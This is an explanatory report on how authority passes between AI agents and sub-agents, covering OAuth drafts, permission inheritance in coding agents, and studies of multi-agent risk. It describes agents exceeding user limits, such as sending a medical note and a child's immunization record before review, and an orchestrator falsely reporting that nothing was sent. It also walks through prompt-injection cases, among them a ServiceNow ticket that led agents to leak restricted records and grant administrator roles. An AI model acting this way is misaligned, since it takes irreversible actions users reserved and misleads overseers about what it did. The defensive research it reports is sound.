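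The IETF's steering group has approved the draft, according to Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026). The IETF's ballot text mentions many implementations, including version 26.5 of the identity server Keycloak.

### The grant behind Cross App Access

Identity chaining leaves many details open. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) specifies them for a common special case, where the provider already lets the employee log in through her own company's identity provider. Okta promotes this pattern as Cross App Access. Unlike general identity chaining, it needs an identity provider that both sides trust.

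In an ordinary OAuth connection, an employee clicks through a consent screen and the service provider gives the agent a token. The company's identity provider logs her sign-in but not the token, so the company's administrators cannot see which agents have access to what. In SC Media's *No more blind trust*, Parecki, who directs identity standards at Okta, calls this a "massive blind spot".

Cross App Access routes the connection through the identity provider. The employee signs in to the agent, which receives an *identity assertion*, a signed statement of who she is. The agent gives the assertion to the identity provider in exchange for a grant addressed to the payments provider, then gives that grant to the payments provider in exchange for an access token. She sees no consent screen for the payments provider because an administrator has already set the policy.

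The identity provider and the payments provider can each grant less than the agent asked for, though neither has to. In the draft's worked example, the agent asks for read and write access, and the grant includes both. In the draft's other examples, the grant expires after five minutes but the access token lasts a day. Disabling the agent at the identity provider would then stop new grants immediately, but a token issued that morning might still work until the next day.

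The design suits a single agent acting for a user better than an orchestrator with sub-agents. The identity provider must check that the agent presenting the assertion is the one it was meant for, and the payments provider must reject a grant if a different client presents it. So if the orchestrator and the drafting agent have separate registrations, the drafting agent cannot use the assertion the orchestrator received when the employee signed in.

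The company could register both agents as one client, which would hide the drafting agent from the provider. It could let the orchestrator get the access token and forward it, which would have all the drawbacks of forwarding. Or the employee could sign in to each sub-agent separately, which would remove much of the reason for having an orchestrator.

The request can include an actor token, which might solve this problem, but the draft leaves its handling to future extensions, including whether the grant should contain an `act` claim. Parecki and colleagues warn that a client could combine an employee's valid token with the token of an unrelated or less trusted actor, and get a grant that overstates what that actor may do. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors across several kinds of token, but it is a separate draft. A chain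 that continues to another company also needs a new grant there, because an agent may not reuse the first one at a different authorization server.

Vendors are adopting the pattern before the IETF finishes its work. SC Media counts 25 early adopters and reports that the pattern is now an official authorization extension of MCP. Zuplo dates the stable version of that extension to 18 June 2026. On 10 November, Okta announced that its agent products would also work with identity providers from Ping, Descope and Oracle, as the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch reported in *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」の複数サードパーティ製IdPの標準対応を発表* (2026). These announcements show that vendors are interested, but not how many companies use the protocol or whether it has prevented any misuse.

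| Document | What it covers | IETF status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | Exchanging one token for another | Proposed Standard since January 2020 |
| Identity chaining | Exchange between separate authorization servers | Approved; revision 17 in the RFC Editor's queue as of 21 August, not yet an RFC |
| Identity assertion grant (Cross App Access) | Access through an identity provider that both sides trust | Working group draft; revision 04, due to expire on 22 November unless renewed |
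| Actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | Preserving and verifying the chain | Individual draft; revision 01, due to expire on 17 December |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | Describing actors consistently | Individual draft; revision 00, due to expire on 1 November |

Expiry means little by itself, since every IETF draft lapses after six months unless its authors update it. It matters more whether a working group has adopted the draft, as one has with the identity assertion grant. An individual draft represents only its authors.

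### A proposal to extend these standards

In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed a broader framework in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They build on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, the login protocol that runs on top of it, so that companies can keep their existing systems. When a person logs in with OpenID Connect, the application receives an *ID token* containing information about that person. South and colleagues suggest extending this mechanism to agents. Nagabhushanaradhya later proposed a similar extension in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), with claims for an agent's identity and its delegation chain. This is one author's proposal, although the paper's title describes it as a standard extension.

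South and colleagues also borrow from User-Managed Access, an OAuth extension that lets a person control access to her resources from one server. They treat the agents as resources she owns, so she can set a policy once and the server passes it to all of them. In the payment task, a rule against issuing payments could then reach the three sub-agents without depending on how the orchestrator restates it. A policy enforcement point would still be needed to apply the rule.

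According to the summary in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the proposed framework also translates permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can audit. This is meant to address the gap between what the employee typed and what the payments system checks. "Issue nothing until I approve" could become a rule that allows drafts and blocks payments, and the authorization server could use that rule to limit the scope of every later exchange. The system would enforce a wrong translation just as strictly, so someone who understands the task would have to read the rule before the agents start work.

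## When sub-agents multiply access, and when they do not

Limiting each token exchange to what the task needs keeps a sub-agent's *reach* small. An agent's reach, which security writers also call its blast radius, is the set of actions it could carry out if an attacker took control of it or it made a mistake. Reach depends on the agent's permissions and tools rather than on its task. If the orchestrator forwards the employee's token to the anomaly agent, that agent's reach includes issuing payments, although its job is only to compare records.

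Three sub-agents with copies of the employee's token can still do only what her account allows, so copying the token doesn't multiply access in the literal sense. But the copies may give an attacker more places to get at that access, and the claim that sub-agents multiply risk has to depend on this.

### The argument and some arithmetic

The argument has three premises:

1. Each sub-agent receives credentials or tools that it can use.
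2. Nobody narrows them, so each sub-agent has about the same reach as the agent that started it.
3. Each sub-agent reads untrusted content of its own, such as invoices or web pages, which gives an attacker a separate chance to compromise it.

If all three are true, the chance that an attacker gets the full authority grows with the number of sub-agents.

An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters to narrow each sub-agent's access. Suppose a run uses 20 sub-agents and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of compromising each one. The chance that no sub-agent is compromised is 0.99²⁰, or about 81.8%, so in about 18.2% of runs the attacker compromises at least one.

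| Arrangement | Runs with a compromise | What one compromised agent exposes | Average share of the authority exposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the authority | 1% | Everything | 1% |
| 20 sub-agents, each with all of it | 18.2% | Everything | 18.2% |
| 20 sub-agents, each with a different twentieth | 18.2% | One twentieth | 1% |

If all 20 sub-agents have full copies of the access, the chance of full exposure is 18.2%. If each has a separate twentieth, the average exposure is 20 × 1% × 1/20 = 1%, the same as for a single agent, but incidents are more frequent and much smaller. Most companies would probably prefer that. Splitting access can also keep dangerous combinations apart, a benefit not reflected in the average. If one sub-agent can pay vendors and another can change vendors' bank details, an attacker compromises both in one run in 10,000, compared with one in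 100 for a single agent that can do both.

The comparison with a single agent is a little unfair because it assumes that one agent doing the whole job is no more likely to encounter a malicious invoice than a sub-agent doing a twentieth of it. If the single agent reads everything the 20 sub-agents would have read, and each portion carries the same 1% risk, its chance of compromise is also 18.2%. Giving every sub-agent a full copy of the access is then no worse than using the single agent, and giving each a separate twentieth cuts the average exposure from 18.2% to 1%. So the number of agents matters less than the total amount of untrusted material they read. Splitting a task increases that amount only in some cases, such as when several sub-agents search the web for the same thing.

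The assumption that sub-agents are compromised independently is also doubtful. They often run on the same model, so they may share its weaknesses, and they may all read the same invoice. In the extreme case, where an attacker compromises either all 20 or none, the chance of a compromise falls back to 1%, but a compromise exposes everything, even if each sub-agent holds only a twentieth of the access. Correlation therefore makes giving every sub-agent full access look better and dividing access among them look worse.

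Sub-agents can also inherit a compromise from their parent. *When Child Inherits* (2026) formally models how agents start other agents. It gives each sub-agent a set of capabilities and a separate setting that determines whether it inherits all, part or none of its parent's memory. If the parent has read an injected instruction, a sub-agent that inherits its full memory starts with that instruction in memory, even if the sub-agent's permissions are narrow.

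### What Claude Code and Codex pass on

Whether a sub-agent has narrower permissions than the main conversation depends partly on the defaults. In Claude Code, as described earlier, a sub-agent whose definition lists no tools receives most of those available to the main conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, a sub-agent also inherits the main conversation's permission mode, which determines which actions need the user's approval, unless its definition sets another. If the main conversation skips permission prompts or accepts file edits automatically, the sub-agent does the same, and Claude Code ignores any stricter mode in its definition. A restricted tool list still applies, so removing the writing and command-line tools is a more reliable way to make a sub-agent read-only than setting its mode.

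A sub-agent can also have more access than its parent. A developer can connect it to MCP servers that the main conversation doesn't have, which Anthropic suggests doing to keep tool descriptions out of the main context. When the main conversation requires approval for each edit, a sub-agent's definition can let it edit without approval, but it can't skip all prompts unless the main conversation does.

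A user's approval of one sub-agent's action can also extend to other agents. A sub-agent running in the background sends its permission prompts to the user's main session. If she answers one with a choice that lasts beyond that call, Claude Code applies her answer to the whole session, including the main conversation and all other sub-agents. She may think she is approving that kind of action for only one sub-agent.

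Claude Code can run up to 20 sub-agents at once by default, in up to three layers below the main conversation, with no limit on the total over a session.

OpenAI's *Subagents* lists tighter default limits for Codex, the company's coding agent, of six open agent threads and one layer of sub-agents. Permissions work in much the same way. A sub-agent inherits the parent's sandbox policy, which restricts what its commands can touch, and its connections to MCP servers unless the sub-agent's definition sets others. A developer can mark a custom agent as read-only. But Codex also reapplies any sandbox or approval choices the user made during the session, even if the sub-agent's file sets different defaults. A user who loosens the restrictions may therefore loosen them for a sub-agent that someone else defined as read-only. OpenAI's documentation still described the inheritance this way in June 2026.

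The premise that nobody narrows permissions fairly describes the defaults in both products, with exceptions such as Claude Code's built-in agents for exploring code and planning, which have only read-only tools. But a developer can restrict a sub-agent's tools or sandbox in a line or two of its definition. The documentation doesn't show how many developers do so.

### Four frameworks and a hijacked agent

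In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) looked at the same question in software that companies use to build their own agents. They designed the test themselves, and they work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product for controlling agents. They apply a strict standard, assuming that an attacker fully controls the model's output and asking whether the agent can still exceed the authority delegated to it.

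They consider four attacks. An attacker may use injected content to make an agent misuse its legitimate authority, steal a token and use it elsewhere, get an agent to call a tool outside its task, or compromise a sub-agent that holds more authority than its task needs. For each framework, they record whether the default configuration prevents each attack.

| Framework and version | How they examined it | Result |
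|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran a real workflow, with a script in place of the model | Defaults prevent none of the four attacks |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that executes tools | Defaults prevent none of the four |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that executes tools | Defaults prevent none of the four |
| MCP authorization rules, July 2026 | Read the specification | Partial protection against stolen tokens, none against the other three attacks |

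They also drew up eight requirements, which include narrowing authority at each handoff, short-lived credentials, revocation, and enforcement outside the model. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen meet none of them by default. MCP meets the one for short-lived credentials and partly meets five others, but it has no rule for narrowing authority when one agent delegates to another. (The MCP ratings are a little shaky. A second table in the paper rates the same rules differently on key rotation, revocation and audit.)

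These results are less damning than they sound, because none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system. They run the tools a developer connects, and the developer decides who may use them. Dantuluri and Sundi wanted to know what happens after a model goes wrong, so it was reasonable to replace the model with a script, but their results don't show how often models go wrong.

Dantuluri and Sundi cite a separate audit of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit. Mellafe Zuvic, who conducted the audit, found that by default none of them checks the actual values in each call a model makes before running the call. The audit looked at single agents, so it supports the finding about missing checks but not any claim specific to delegation.

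Dantuluri and Sundi measured how many actions a compromised sub-agent could carry out in 2,000 random delegation scenarios. Their synthetic environment had 8,100 possible actions, each pairing a tool with a resource. When the primary agent passed a broad bearer token unchanged to its sub-agent, the compromised sub-agent could carry out all 8,100 actions in every scenario. They also tested a *broker*, a component outside the model that issues a narrower token at each handoff and checks each call against it. When every call went through the broker, the compromised sub-agent could carry out 1.5 actions on average, exactly those in the sub-task delegated to it.

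This is a 5,400-fold reduction, but the ratio means very little because it follows from the set-up, in which the shared token covers every action and the broker permits only the delegated ones. If the environment had contained 810 actions, the reduction would have been a tenth as large. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this, and say the more important result is that reach under the broker depends on the task, while reach under the shared token grows with the company's systems. This seems right, but it would be true without the 2,000 scenarios, so the experiment is best read as a check that the broker works as designed.

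The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the identity of the software it belonged to. Dantuluri and Sundi report this as an assumption of the design. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a model's response time. But they have not released the broker's code, so others can't easily repeat the tests. They also have not yet tried the broker inside any of the frameworks or with a live model.

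The test also leaves out the difficult part of the job, which is working out which actions a sub-task needs. The synthetic environment gives the broker those one or two actions, but in a company somebody would have to identify them for the drafting agent.

Their paper also cites a measurement relevant to the first premise, that sub-agents receive credentials they can use. Zhou and colleagues examined 7,973 live remote MCP servers and found that over 40% exposed tools without authentication. An agent that can connect to such a server can use those tools without a credential, so withholding one from a sub-agent would not reduce its access there.

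### How a weak agent gets a stronger one to act

Giving each of 20 sub-agents a separate twentieth of the access limits the damage only if a compromised sub-agent can't get the other 19 to act for it. If it can, it effectively has their access too, and the chance of full exposure in the illustrative case goes back up to 18.2%.

This is the confused deputy problem again, which is much older than agents. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the example Hardy used to describe it in 1988. A compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to write its debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote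 the bills.

*Proof-of-Continuity* defines a deputy as confused whenever a request causes it to use a permission the requester lacks, however the deputy works. This definition includes arrangements that companies choose on purpose, such as letting members of a Slack channel ask Claude to read repositories they can't open themselves. Whether a confused deputy is a security failure therefore depends on what the company meant to allow.

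Hardy's compiler received the filename through the input meant for filenames, but an agent may receive the attacker's request in a document it was only supposed to read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives an example close to the payment task. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the original task was read-only, and the sub-agent calls the payments tool with a valid credential. The payments service can identify the caller but cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

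The sub-agent in this example goes wrong because it treats a message from the orchestrator as a legitimate instruction. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) calls this implicit trust and notes that it also occurs in the other direction, when a powerful agent accepts a forged summary from a weak one. Some implicit trust is hard to avoid, since a sub-agent that questioned every instruction would be of little use.

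*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates the attack in a home-automation setting. A third-party search agent has only a web-search tool, but it can send messages to a trusted agent that controls a smart lock. A search agent built with malicious instructions gets the lock agent to perform privileged actions, and a benign one can do the same after reading a web page with injected instructions. The paper calls this weakness pervasive in current multi-agent systems. Its demonstrations show that the attack works, but not how often it would succeed against a company that had tried to prevent it.

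In another variant, the weak agent starts a new agent instead of finding a stronger one, gives it the permissions that the weak agent lacks, and delegates the forbidden action to it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this is only possible where agents can start other agents. This variant also requires that nothing limits the new agent to its parent's permissions. An orchestrator in Claude Code that starts a sub-agent that has its own MCP server is a mild and usually legitimate case.

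When a sub-agent reports back, Claude Code scans the report for text that imitates Claude Code's own messages or mentions permission settings. It also adds a header stating that any approval claimed in the report is the sub-agent's own and carries no authority from the user. This makes the main agent less likely to mistake injected text for the user's instructions. Anthropic notes that the scan doesn't judge whether content is malicious and doesn't replace limits on what a sub-agent can reach.

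### Now Assist

The clearest commercial example is Now Assist, a set of agents from ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. The security firm AppOmni published a report by Costello, then its chief of security research, on how one Now Assist agent could recruit another. The Hacker News covered the report in November 2025.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that sorts incident tickets and one that reads, creates and updates records, so that only an administrator could use them. He then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket with instructions hidden in its description.

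When the administrator used the sorting agent on the ticket, the agent tried to follow the instructions but couldn't carry them out alone, so the system found the record-management agent. That agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the ordinary user's ticket, where he could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email data out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

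This was possible because Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever started the interaction, here the administrator, and because agents published to the same channel join the same team by default. Agents on a team can discover one another, often without anyone noticing. So an administrator who thought she was using a harmless sorting agent was in effect also using every other agent on its team.

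Requiring both the user and the agent to have permission, as GitLab does, would not have stopped the attack, because the administrator and the record-management agent were both allowed to read and update those records. A single agent that could both sort tickets and update records would probably have followed the same instructions, with less effort. Dividing the two jobs between two agents could have prevented the attack, but the default grouping undid that separation.

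AppOmni has an interest in making this sound alarming, since it launched a product that same month to block such attacks on ServiceNow (AppOmni, 2025). Costello's report also describes tests he ran himself, not an attack on a real company. But the facts don't seem to be in dispute. ServiceNow told him the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation.

The attack works only if the agents' tools run without human approval. Costello advises companies to require approval for powerful tools and to divide agents into separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one task. He expects separate teams to limit the damage from a successful injection rather than prevent one.

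### Whether more agents mean more misuse

Unlike the evidence above, *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent with several on the same tasks. The researchers, academics who don't appear to be selling a product, took three existing tests of whether an agent will carry out harmful requests and ran them with 13 arrangements of agents. They kept the harmful requests, the environment and the scoring the same, and varied how the agents divided the work, who could talk to whom, and how much each agent could see.

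The table gives the share of harmful tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed, for 100 browser tasks and 160 coding tasks.

| Arrangement | Browser tasks | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| Orchestrator and one sub-agent | 5.0% | 14.4% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% |
| Orchestrator and three specialists | 27.0% | 23.8% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% |
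| Four specialists in a fixed sequence | 16.0% | 42.5% |
| Four specialists talking freely, no orchestrator | 7.0% | 20.6% |

Most arrangements with several agents were less safe than a single agent, some much less. Browser agents with two specialists completed 3.8 times as many harmful tasks as the single agent and were slightly better at harmless ones. A company that tested only for performance would therefore have chosen the more dangerous design.

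The harm did not grow steadily with the number of agents, as it would if each added agent simply multiplied it. Two specialists were less safe than four on both sets of tasks. An orchestrator with one sub-agent was safer than a single agent for browsing but less safe for coding. The fixed sequence was the least safe arrangement for coding and a middling one for browsing.

Hagag and colleagues attribute the increase to the limited information each agent has. An orchestrator breaks a harmful request into harmless-looking steps, such as opening a page or filling in a form, and each specialist carries out its step without being told the purpose, so no agent evaluates the whole task. In the browser, agents refused more often when they communicated freely and each had access to the goal. Sharing the full history among agents should also help if this explanation is right, but it made little difference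 in the browser and helped consistently in only one of the six combinations they tested.

Results varied widely by model. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement, and none of the harmful coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at or below 7% in the browser. The open model Qwen3-VL rose from 9% to 40% with two specialists. Most of the published figures come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they probably overstate the effect for companies that use recent models with strong safety training. They may not overstate it for companies that use cheaper models for their sub-agents. The third test, of agents operating a desktop computer, showed smaller increases, but it included only 44 harmful tasks, so the difference between 4.5% and 9.1% is two tasks.

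The study is good evidence that dividing a task can weaken one safeguard, the model's refusal of harmful requests. The attacker in the study is the user making the request. Hagag and colleagues did not test prompt injection or vary the agents' credentials, so their figures can't replace the 1% in the illustrative case. But the figures do make it harder to believe that a sub-agent's chance of misuse stays the same however a company arranges its agents.

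### Using sub-agents to separate privileges

In the vendor-payment task, the agent that reads invoices doesn't need to write anything, and the agent that writes the batch doesn't need to read the invoices. If a single agent did both, a malicious invoice would go directly to an agent that can change payment records. Splitting the task removes that direct route, so it can make the company safer. Several researchers have built defences on this idea.

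*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), on the open-source agent OpenClaw, states that an agent that processes untrusted content should not hold dangerous tools, such as those for sending, deleting or executing things. In its design, one agent reads the content and writes a structured summary, and a second agent acts on the summary.

The separation between the two agents is incomplete. In the paper's tests, 63.7% of injections reached the first agent's summaries. The paper argues that the structured format stopped the second agent from acting on them, but acknowledges that an attacker who could hide instructions in the summary's fields would weaken the defence. A simple pattern-matching check screens what passes between the agents, but a careful attacker could probably get past it.

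*Twin Agent* (2026) limits how much information can pass between agents. One agent explores the untrusted material and may send only short hints to a second, privileged agent that does the work. On three sets of tests, this substantially reduced the success of attacks while preserving much of the original agent's usefulness. Designers can adjust the balance between security and usefulness by changing the length of the hints. The design has no formal guarantee, and a stronger attack might still succeed.

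*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) restricts the form of the message instead. The quarantined agent, which reads the untrusted content, can pass on only values that fit a fixed schema. This approach is meant to provide a guarantee, and it requires at least two sub-agents, so a company with a single-agent system would have to add another.

In the payment task, the retrieval agent might pass on a vendor number, an invoice number and an amount, with no room for a sentence such as "issue this payment now". Designing such a schema takes work, and the researchers needed considerable testing to find one for an agent that fixes software bugs. The schema also doesn't ensure that the values are true. A malicious invoice could still cause the retrieval agent to report $90,000 instead of $9,000, and the drafting agent would receive a number that fits the schema.

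## How a user's limits get lost between agents

A fixed schema can protect the drafting agent from a malicious invoice, but it doesn't ensure that the agent receives the employee's instruction to issue nothing until she approves. That instruction can be lost along the way even if every invoice is genuine. *Authorization drift* is the weakening or loss of a user's limits as agents restate a task and pass it on, with no attacker involved.

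Li, Ma and colleagues call this problem "constraint drift" in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026), one of the papers that Xu and colleagues set out to follow up with measurements. In MasDrift, each handoff preserves a limit, weakens it or leaves it out. A message that treats a condition as already met counts as weakening the limit. A run shows drift if the limit is weak or missing by the time the work reaches the agent that acts.

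### From "issue nothing" to an agent that can pay

Suppose the batch is large, and the drafting agent starts a sub-agent of its own to assemble it.

| Handoff | What the receiver reads | The employee's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Employee to orchestrator | Validate the pending vendor payments and prepare the batch. Issue nothing before I approve. | Stated |
| Orchestrator to drafting agent | Prepare the validated vendor payments as a batch for approval. | Weakened |
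| Drafting agent to its sub-agent | Complete the vendor payment batch from these validated records. | Absent |

The orchestrator's message replaces the prohibition with the phrase "for approval", which describes the batch's purpose but doesn't tell the drafting agent to wait, or for whom. The drafting agent then leaves the phrase out, as anyone shortening a message might. The last agent has a list of validated payments, an instruction to complete the batch, and tools for drafting, issuing and posting, so it could reasonably take "complete" to include issuing the payments.

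A prompt injection filter would not flag these messages, because none of them contains hostile text. Tallam (2026) argues more generally in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that even if malicious text could not fool a model, a company would still have to decide what authority passes from one agent to the next.

Excess permissions are also a separate problem, although they make drift dangerous. An agent that loses the limit can't issue payments early if it has no tool for issuing them. But some agent will need that tool once the employee approves the batch, and that agent could use it too early even if it has only the permissions its task needs.

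### 600 tasks without an attacker

Xu and colleagues built 600 office tasks like the vendor-payment one, in eight fields including finance, healthcare and law. Each task comes with about 11 tools on average. Some do the required work, some carry out actions the user has reserved, and some are irrelevant, so that an agent can't infer from the list which actions are off limits. Users reserve about three actions per task, and 99% of those are irreversible.

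The tasks ran in nine arrangements. One was a single agent. Three were networks of two, four or eight peers, in which any agent could hand the task to any other. Three were hierarchies with one, two or three levels of supervisors that divided the work among workers at the bottom. The last two gave specialised roles to the agents in the four-peer network and the two-level hierarchy.

Five configurations each used a single model throughout: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.6 Sol. A sixth paired Nano with Sol, the stronger of the two OpenAI models.

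Ordinary software counted an unauthorized action whenever an agent called a reserved tool and the call took effect, so these counts don't depend on anyone's interpretation. It is harder to decide whether the limit was passed on in a handoff, and a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged this from the messages. On 132 runs that people had also labelled, it agreed with them 91% of the time and found 83% of the lost limits.

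The table averages the five single-model configurations, without any defence.

| Arrangement | Agents | Tasks with an unauthorized action | Tasks completed | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 0.4% | 85.1% | 6 |
| Peers | 2 | 0.8% | 87.0% | 10 |
| Peers | 4 | 0.8% | 86.3% | 10 |
| Peers | 8 | 0.6% | 85.7% | 10 |
| One level of supervisors | 3 | 2.7% | 93.9% | 15 |
| Two levels | 7 | 11.7% | 98.1% | 33 |
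| Three levels | 15 | 19.8% | 98.6% | 69 |

With the specialised variants included, the averages are 0.7% for peer networks and 11.7% for hierarchies. The number of agents can't be the main reason for this gap, since eight peers did no worse than two, while a three-level hierarchy with eight workers did far worse. Xu and colleagues think hierarchies do worse because the request is always restated at least once before it reaches the workers, whereas in a peer network the agent that receives the user's own words also does some of the work.

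Hierarchies complete more tasks, which is a good reason to use them. But a third level of supervisors isn't worth adding, because it raises task completion by about 0.4 points and unauthorized actions by 8.1 points.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to depth, because agents in the three-level hierarchy made about 11 times as many tool calls as the single agent, and every call is another chance to do something forbidden. Dividing the published averages roughly corrects for this. Reserved calls that took effect made up about 0.07% of all tool calls for the single agent, 0.5% with one level of supervisors, and 1.1% with either two or three. So a hierarchy seems to make each call riskier, but adding a third level mostly increases the number of calls.

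The agents' standing instructions also differed. The single agent's instructions made it responsible "for staying within what the user asked for", while workers in a hierarchy had to finish their part end to end, using every relevant tool. But supervisors had to write their messages under fixed headings, including one for the user's authorization boundary, which should have helped preserve the user's limit. Xu and colleagues sensibly evaluate each arrangement as a whole and don't attribute all of the effect to depth. Each task ran only once in each combination of model, arrangement and defence, so small differences mean little.

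Although peer networks were safer in some respects, with DeepSeek they disclosed sensitive material to someone outside its permitted audience in 9.5% to 18% of tasks, compared with 1.2% for a single agent. Such a disclosure can be in the content of a tool call. In one run with a hierarchy, agents audited a support queue for exposed personal data and sent messages to an outside compliance office before the user had reviewed the findings. Two of the messages contained the findings, and one contained only a draft's ID. A policy enforcement point that checked only the tool's name could not have distinguished between them.

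### Lost limits and ignored limits

Xu and colleagues report that 88.2% of the lost limits disappeared or weakened at the first handoff. In three-level hierarchies, the share was still 71.9%. They conclude that adding levels doesn't cause limits to be lost more often, but does add agents that can act after a limit is lost.

The evidence that most losses occur at the first handoff is strongest for teams led by Sol, whose two configurations account for about three-quarters of the recorded losses. With DeepSeek, only 52.7% of losses occurred at the first handoff. The Qwen count looks wrong, because the paper reports 733 losses but its own loss rates imply about 55.

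There is a bigger difficulty with the idea that agents overstep because the limit got lost. In three-level hierarchies, the two rates hardly match.

| Model | Tasks with an unauthorized action | Tasks where the judge found a lost limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 33.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.0% | 50.5% |

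With Qwen, agents took a reserved action in at least 32% of tasks even though the judge rated the limit as having reached them. With Sol, agents often lost the limit but hardly ever took a reserved action as a result. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that how often the limit is lost does not predict how often agents take reserved actions (the correlation across all multi-agent arrangements is slightly negative), but they still describe the failure mainly as the loss of a limit during delegation.

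The judge may have missed many losses, but it would have had to miss nearly all of Qwen's, and it missed only about one in six in the validation runs. The other possibility is that workers received the limit and exceeded it. That isn't authorization drift as the paper defines it, but it would still be a failure of the arrangement, because the same models almost never did this when working alone.

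Restating the limit better helps only if the limit is getting lost, while checking each call works either way.

### A strong lead with weaker workers

Running a strong model at every level of a hierarchy is expensive, so companies have a reason to let one lead and give the rest of the work to cheaper models. In the mixed configuration, Sol led and Nano filled every other position. Across the four hierarchies, this team took unauthorized actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% when Sol did everything. (The paper also gives 12.5% and 0.6%, which include the peer networks, where violations were rare with either team.)

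The mixed team, with Sol leading Nano workers, seems to combine the worse habit of each model. As the lead, Sol often left the limit out when it restated the task, and the judge found a lost limit in about half the runs of both Sol-led teams. Sol workers usually held back anyway, but Nano workers often didn't. Nano being less careful doesn't explain the result by itself, because Nano did better without Sol, at 9.4% when it filled every position. When Nano led, the judge found a lost limit in fewer than 2% of runs.

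In one run, a cardiologist asked for a consultation note to sign before it went back to the referring doctor. Sol's restatement, about 1,700 characters long, included the request for a note marked for signature but omitted that nobody could send it yet. Three Nano workers each sent the note to the referring doctor, released it to the patient's online portal and filed it in an outside record system.

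Agents below Sol can also lose a user's limit. A clinic staff member wanted a child's immunization record prepared for a school, with a nurse to review it before anything left the clinic. Sol passed this limit on correctly, but a Nano supervisor below it gave its two workers an empty message, and both sent the record. A worker in the other branch, which did receive the limit, stopped at the draft and asked the user. Sol then wrongly reported that nothing had been sent.

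Empty messages are partly a product of MasDrift's software, which forwards whatever an agent wrote just before it called the handoff tool, even if the agent wrote nothing. Empty messages also contributed to the cardiology failure. It is unclear how much of the overall result they explain, but a one-level hierarchy, which has no middle supervisors to pass them on, had far fewer violations than the deeper ones. A developer could fix this easily by rejecting empty handoffs or attaching the user's request to every handoff.

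The figures for Sol alone appear to rest on 200 tasks per arrangement, although Xu and colleagues state that all 600 tasks ran in each. One task in 600 changes a percentage by about 0.17 points, but every Sol rate in the main results is a multiple of 0.5, the change from one task in 200. The paper locates 715 lost limits for Sol, which matches its loss rates for 200 tasks; 600 would give 2,145. Its total of 131.1 million tokens also fits 200 tasks, since 600 would need about 393 million. The figures for the mixed team fit 600.

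Sol's 1.0% would then be 8 violations in 800 runs, compared with about 597 in 2,400 for the mixed team. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. But the two teams may not have done the same tasks, and under this assumption the paper's total of 90,000 runs would be too high.

### Checking calls against the original request

Xu and colleagues tested two defences, both of which begin by turning the user's request into a policy. A separate model reads the request and the names and descriptions of the tools, and writes one rule for each tool. The rule gives the tool's permitted scope and a stage, which determines when an agent may use it. For the vendor-payment task, the policy included these rules:

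| Tool | Scope | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the batch | The validated pending payments | Now |
| Issue a payment | Payments in the prepared batch | After approval |
| Post to the general ledger | Approved and issued payments from the batch | After approval |
| Search the policy manual | Outside the task | Never |

When an agent calls a tool, a component outside the agents gives the call two scores. The scope score, ρ, is 0 if the call fits the scope, 1 if that is uncertain and 2 if it doesn't fit. The stage score, ζ, is 0 for "now", 1 for "after approval" and 2 for "never". The higher score decides:

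verdict = max(ρ, ζ), where 0 allows the call, 1 asks the user and 2 blocks it.

Drafting the batch scores max(0, 0) = 0, so the call goes through. Issuing a payment in the batch scores max(0, 1) = 1, so the employee has to confirm it. Issuing a payment to a vendor outside the batch scores max(2, 1) = 2, so the component blocks it. The policy can therefore express "not before I approve", which was not possible by intersecting her permissions with the agent's.

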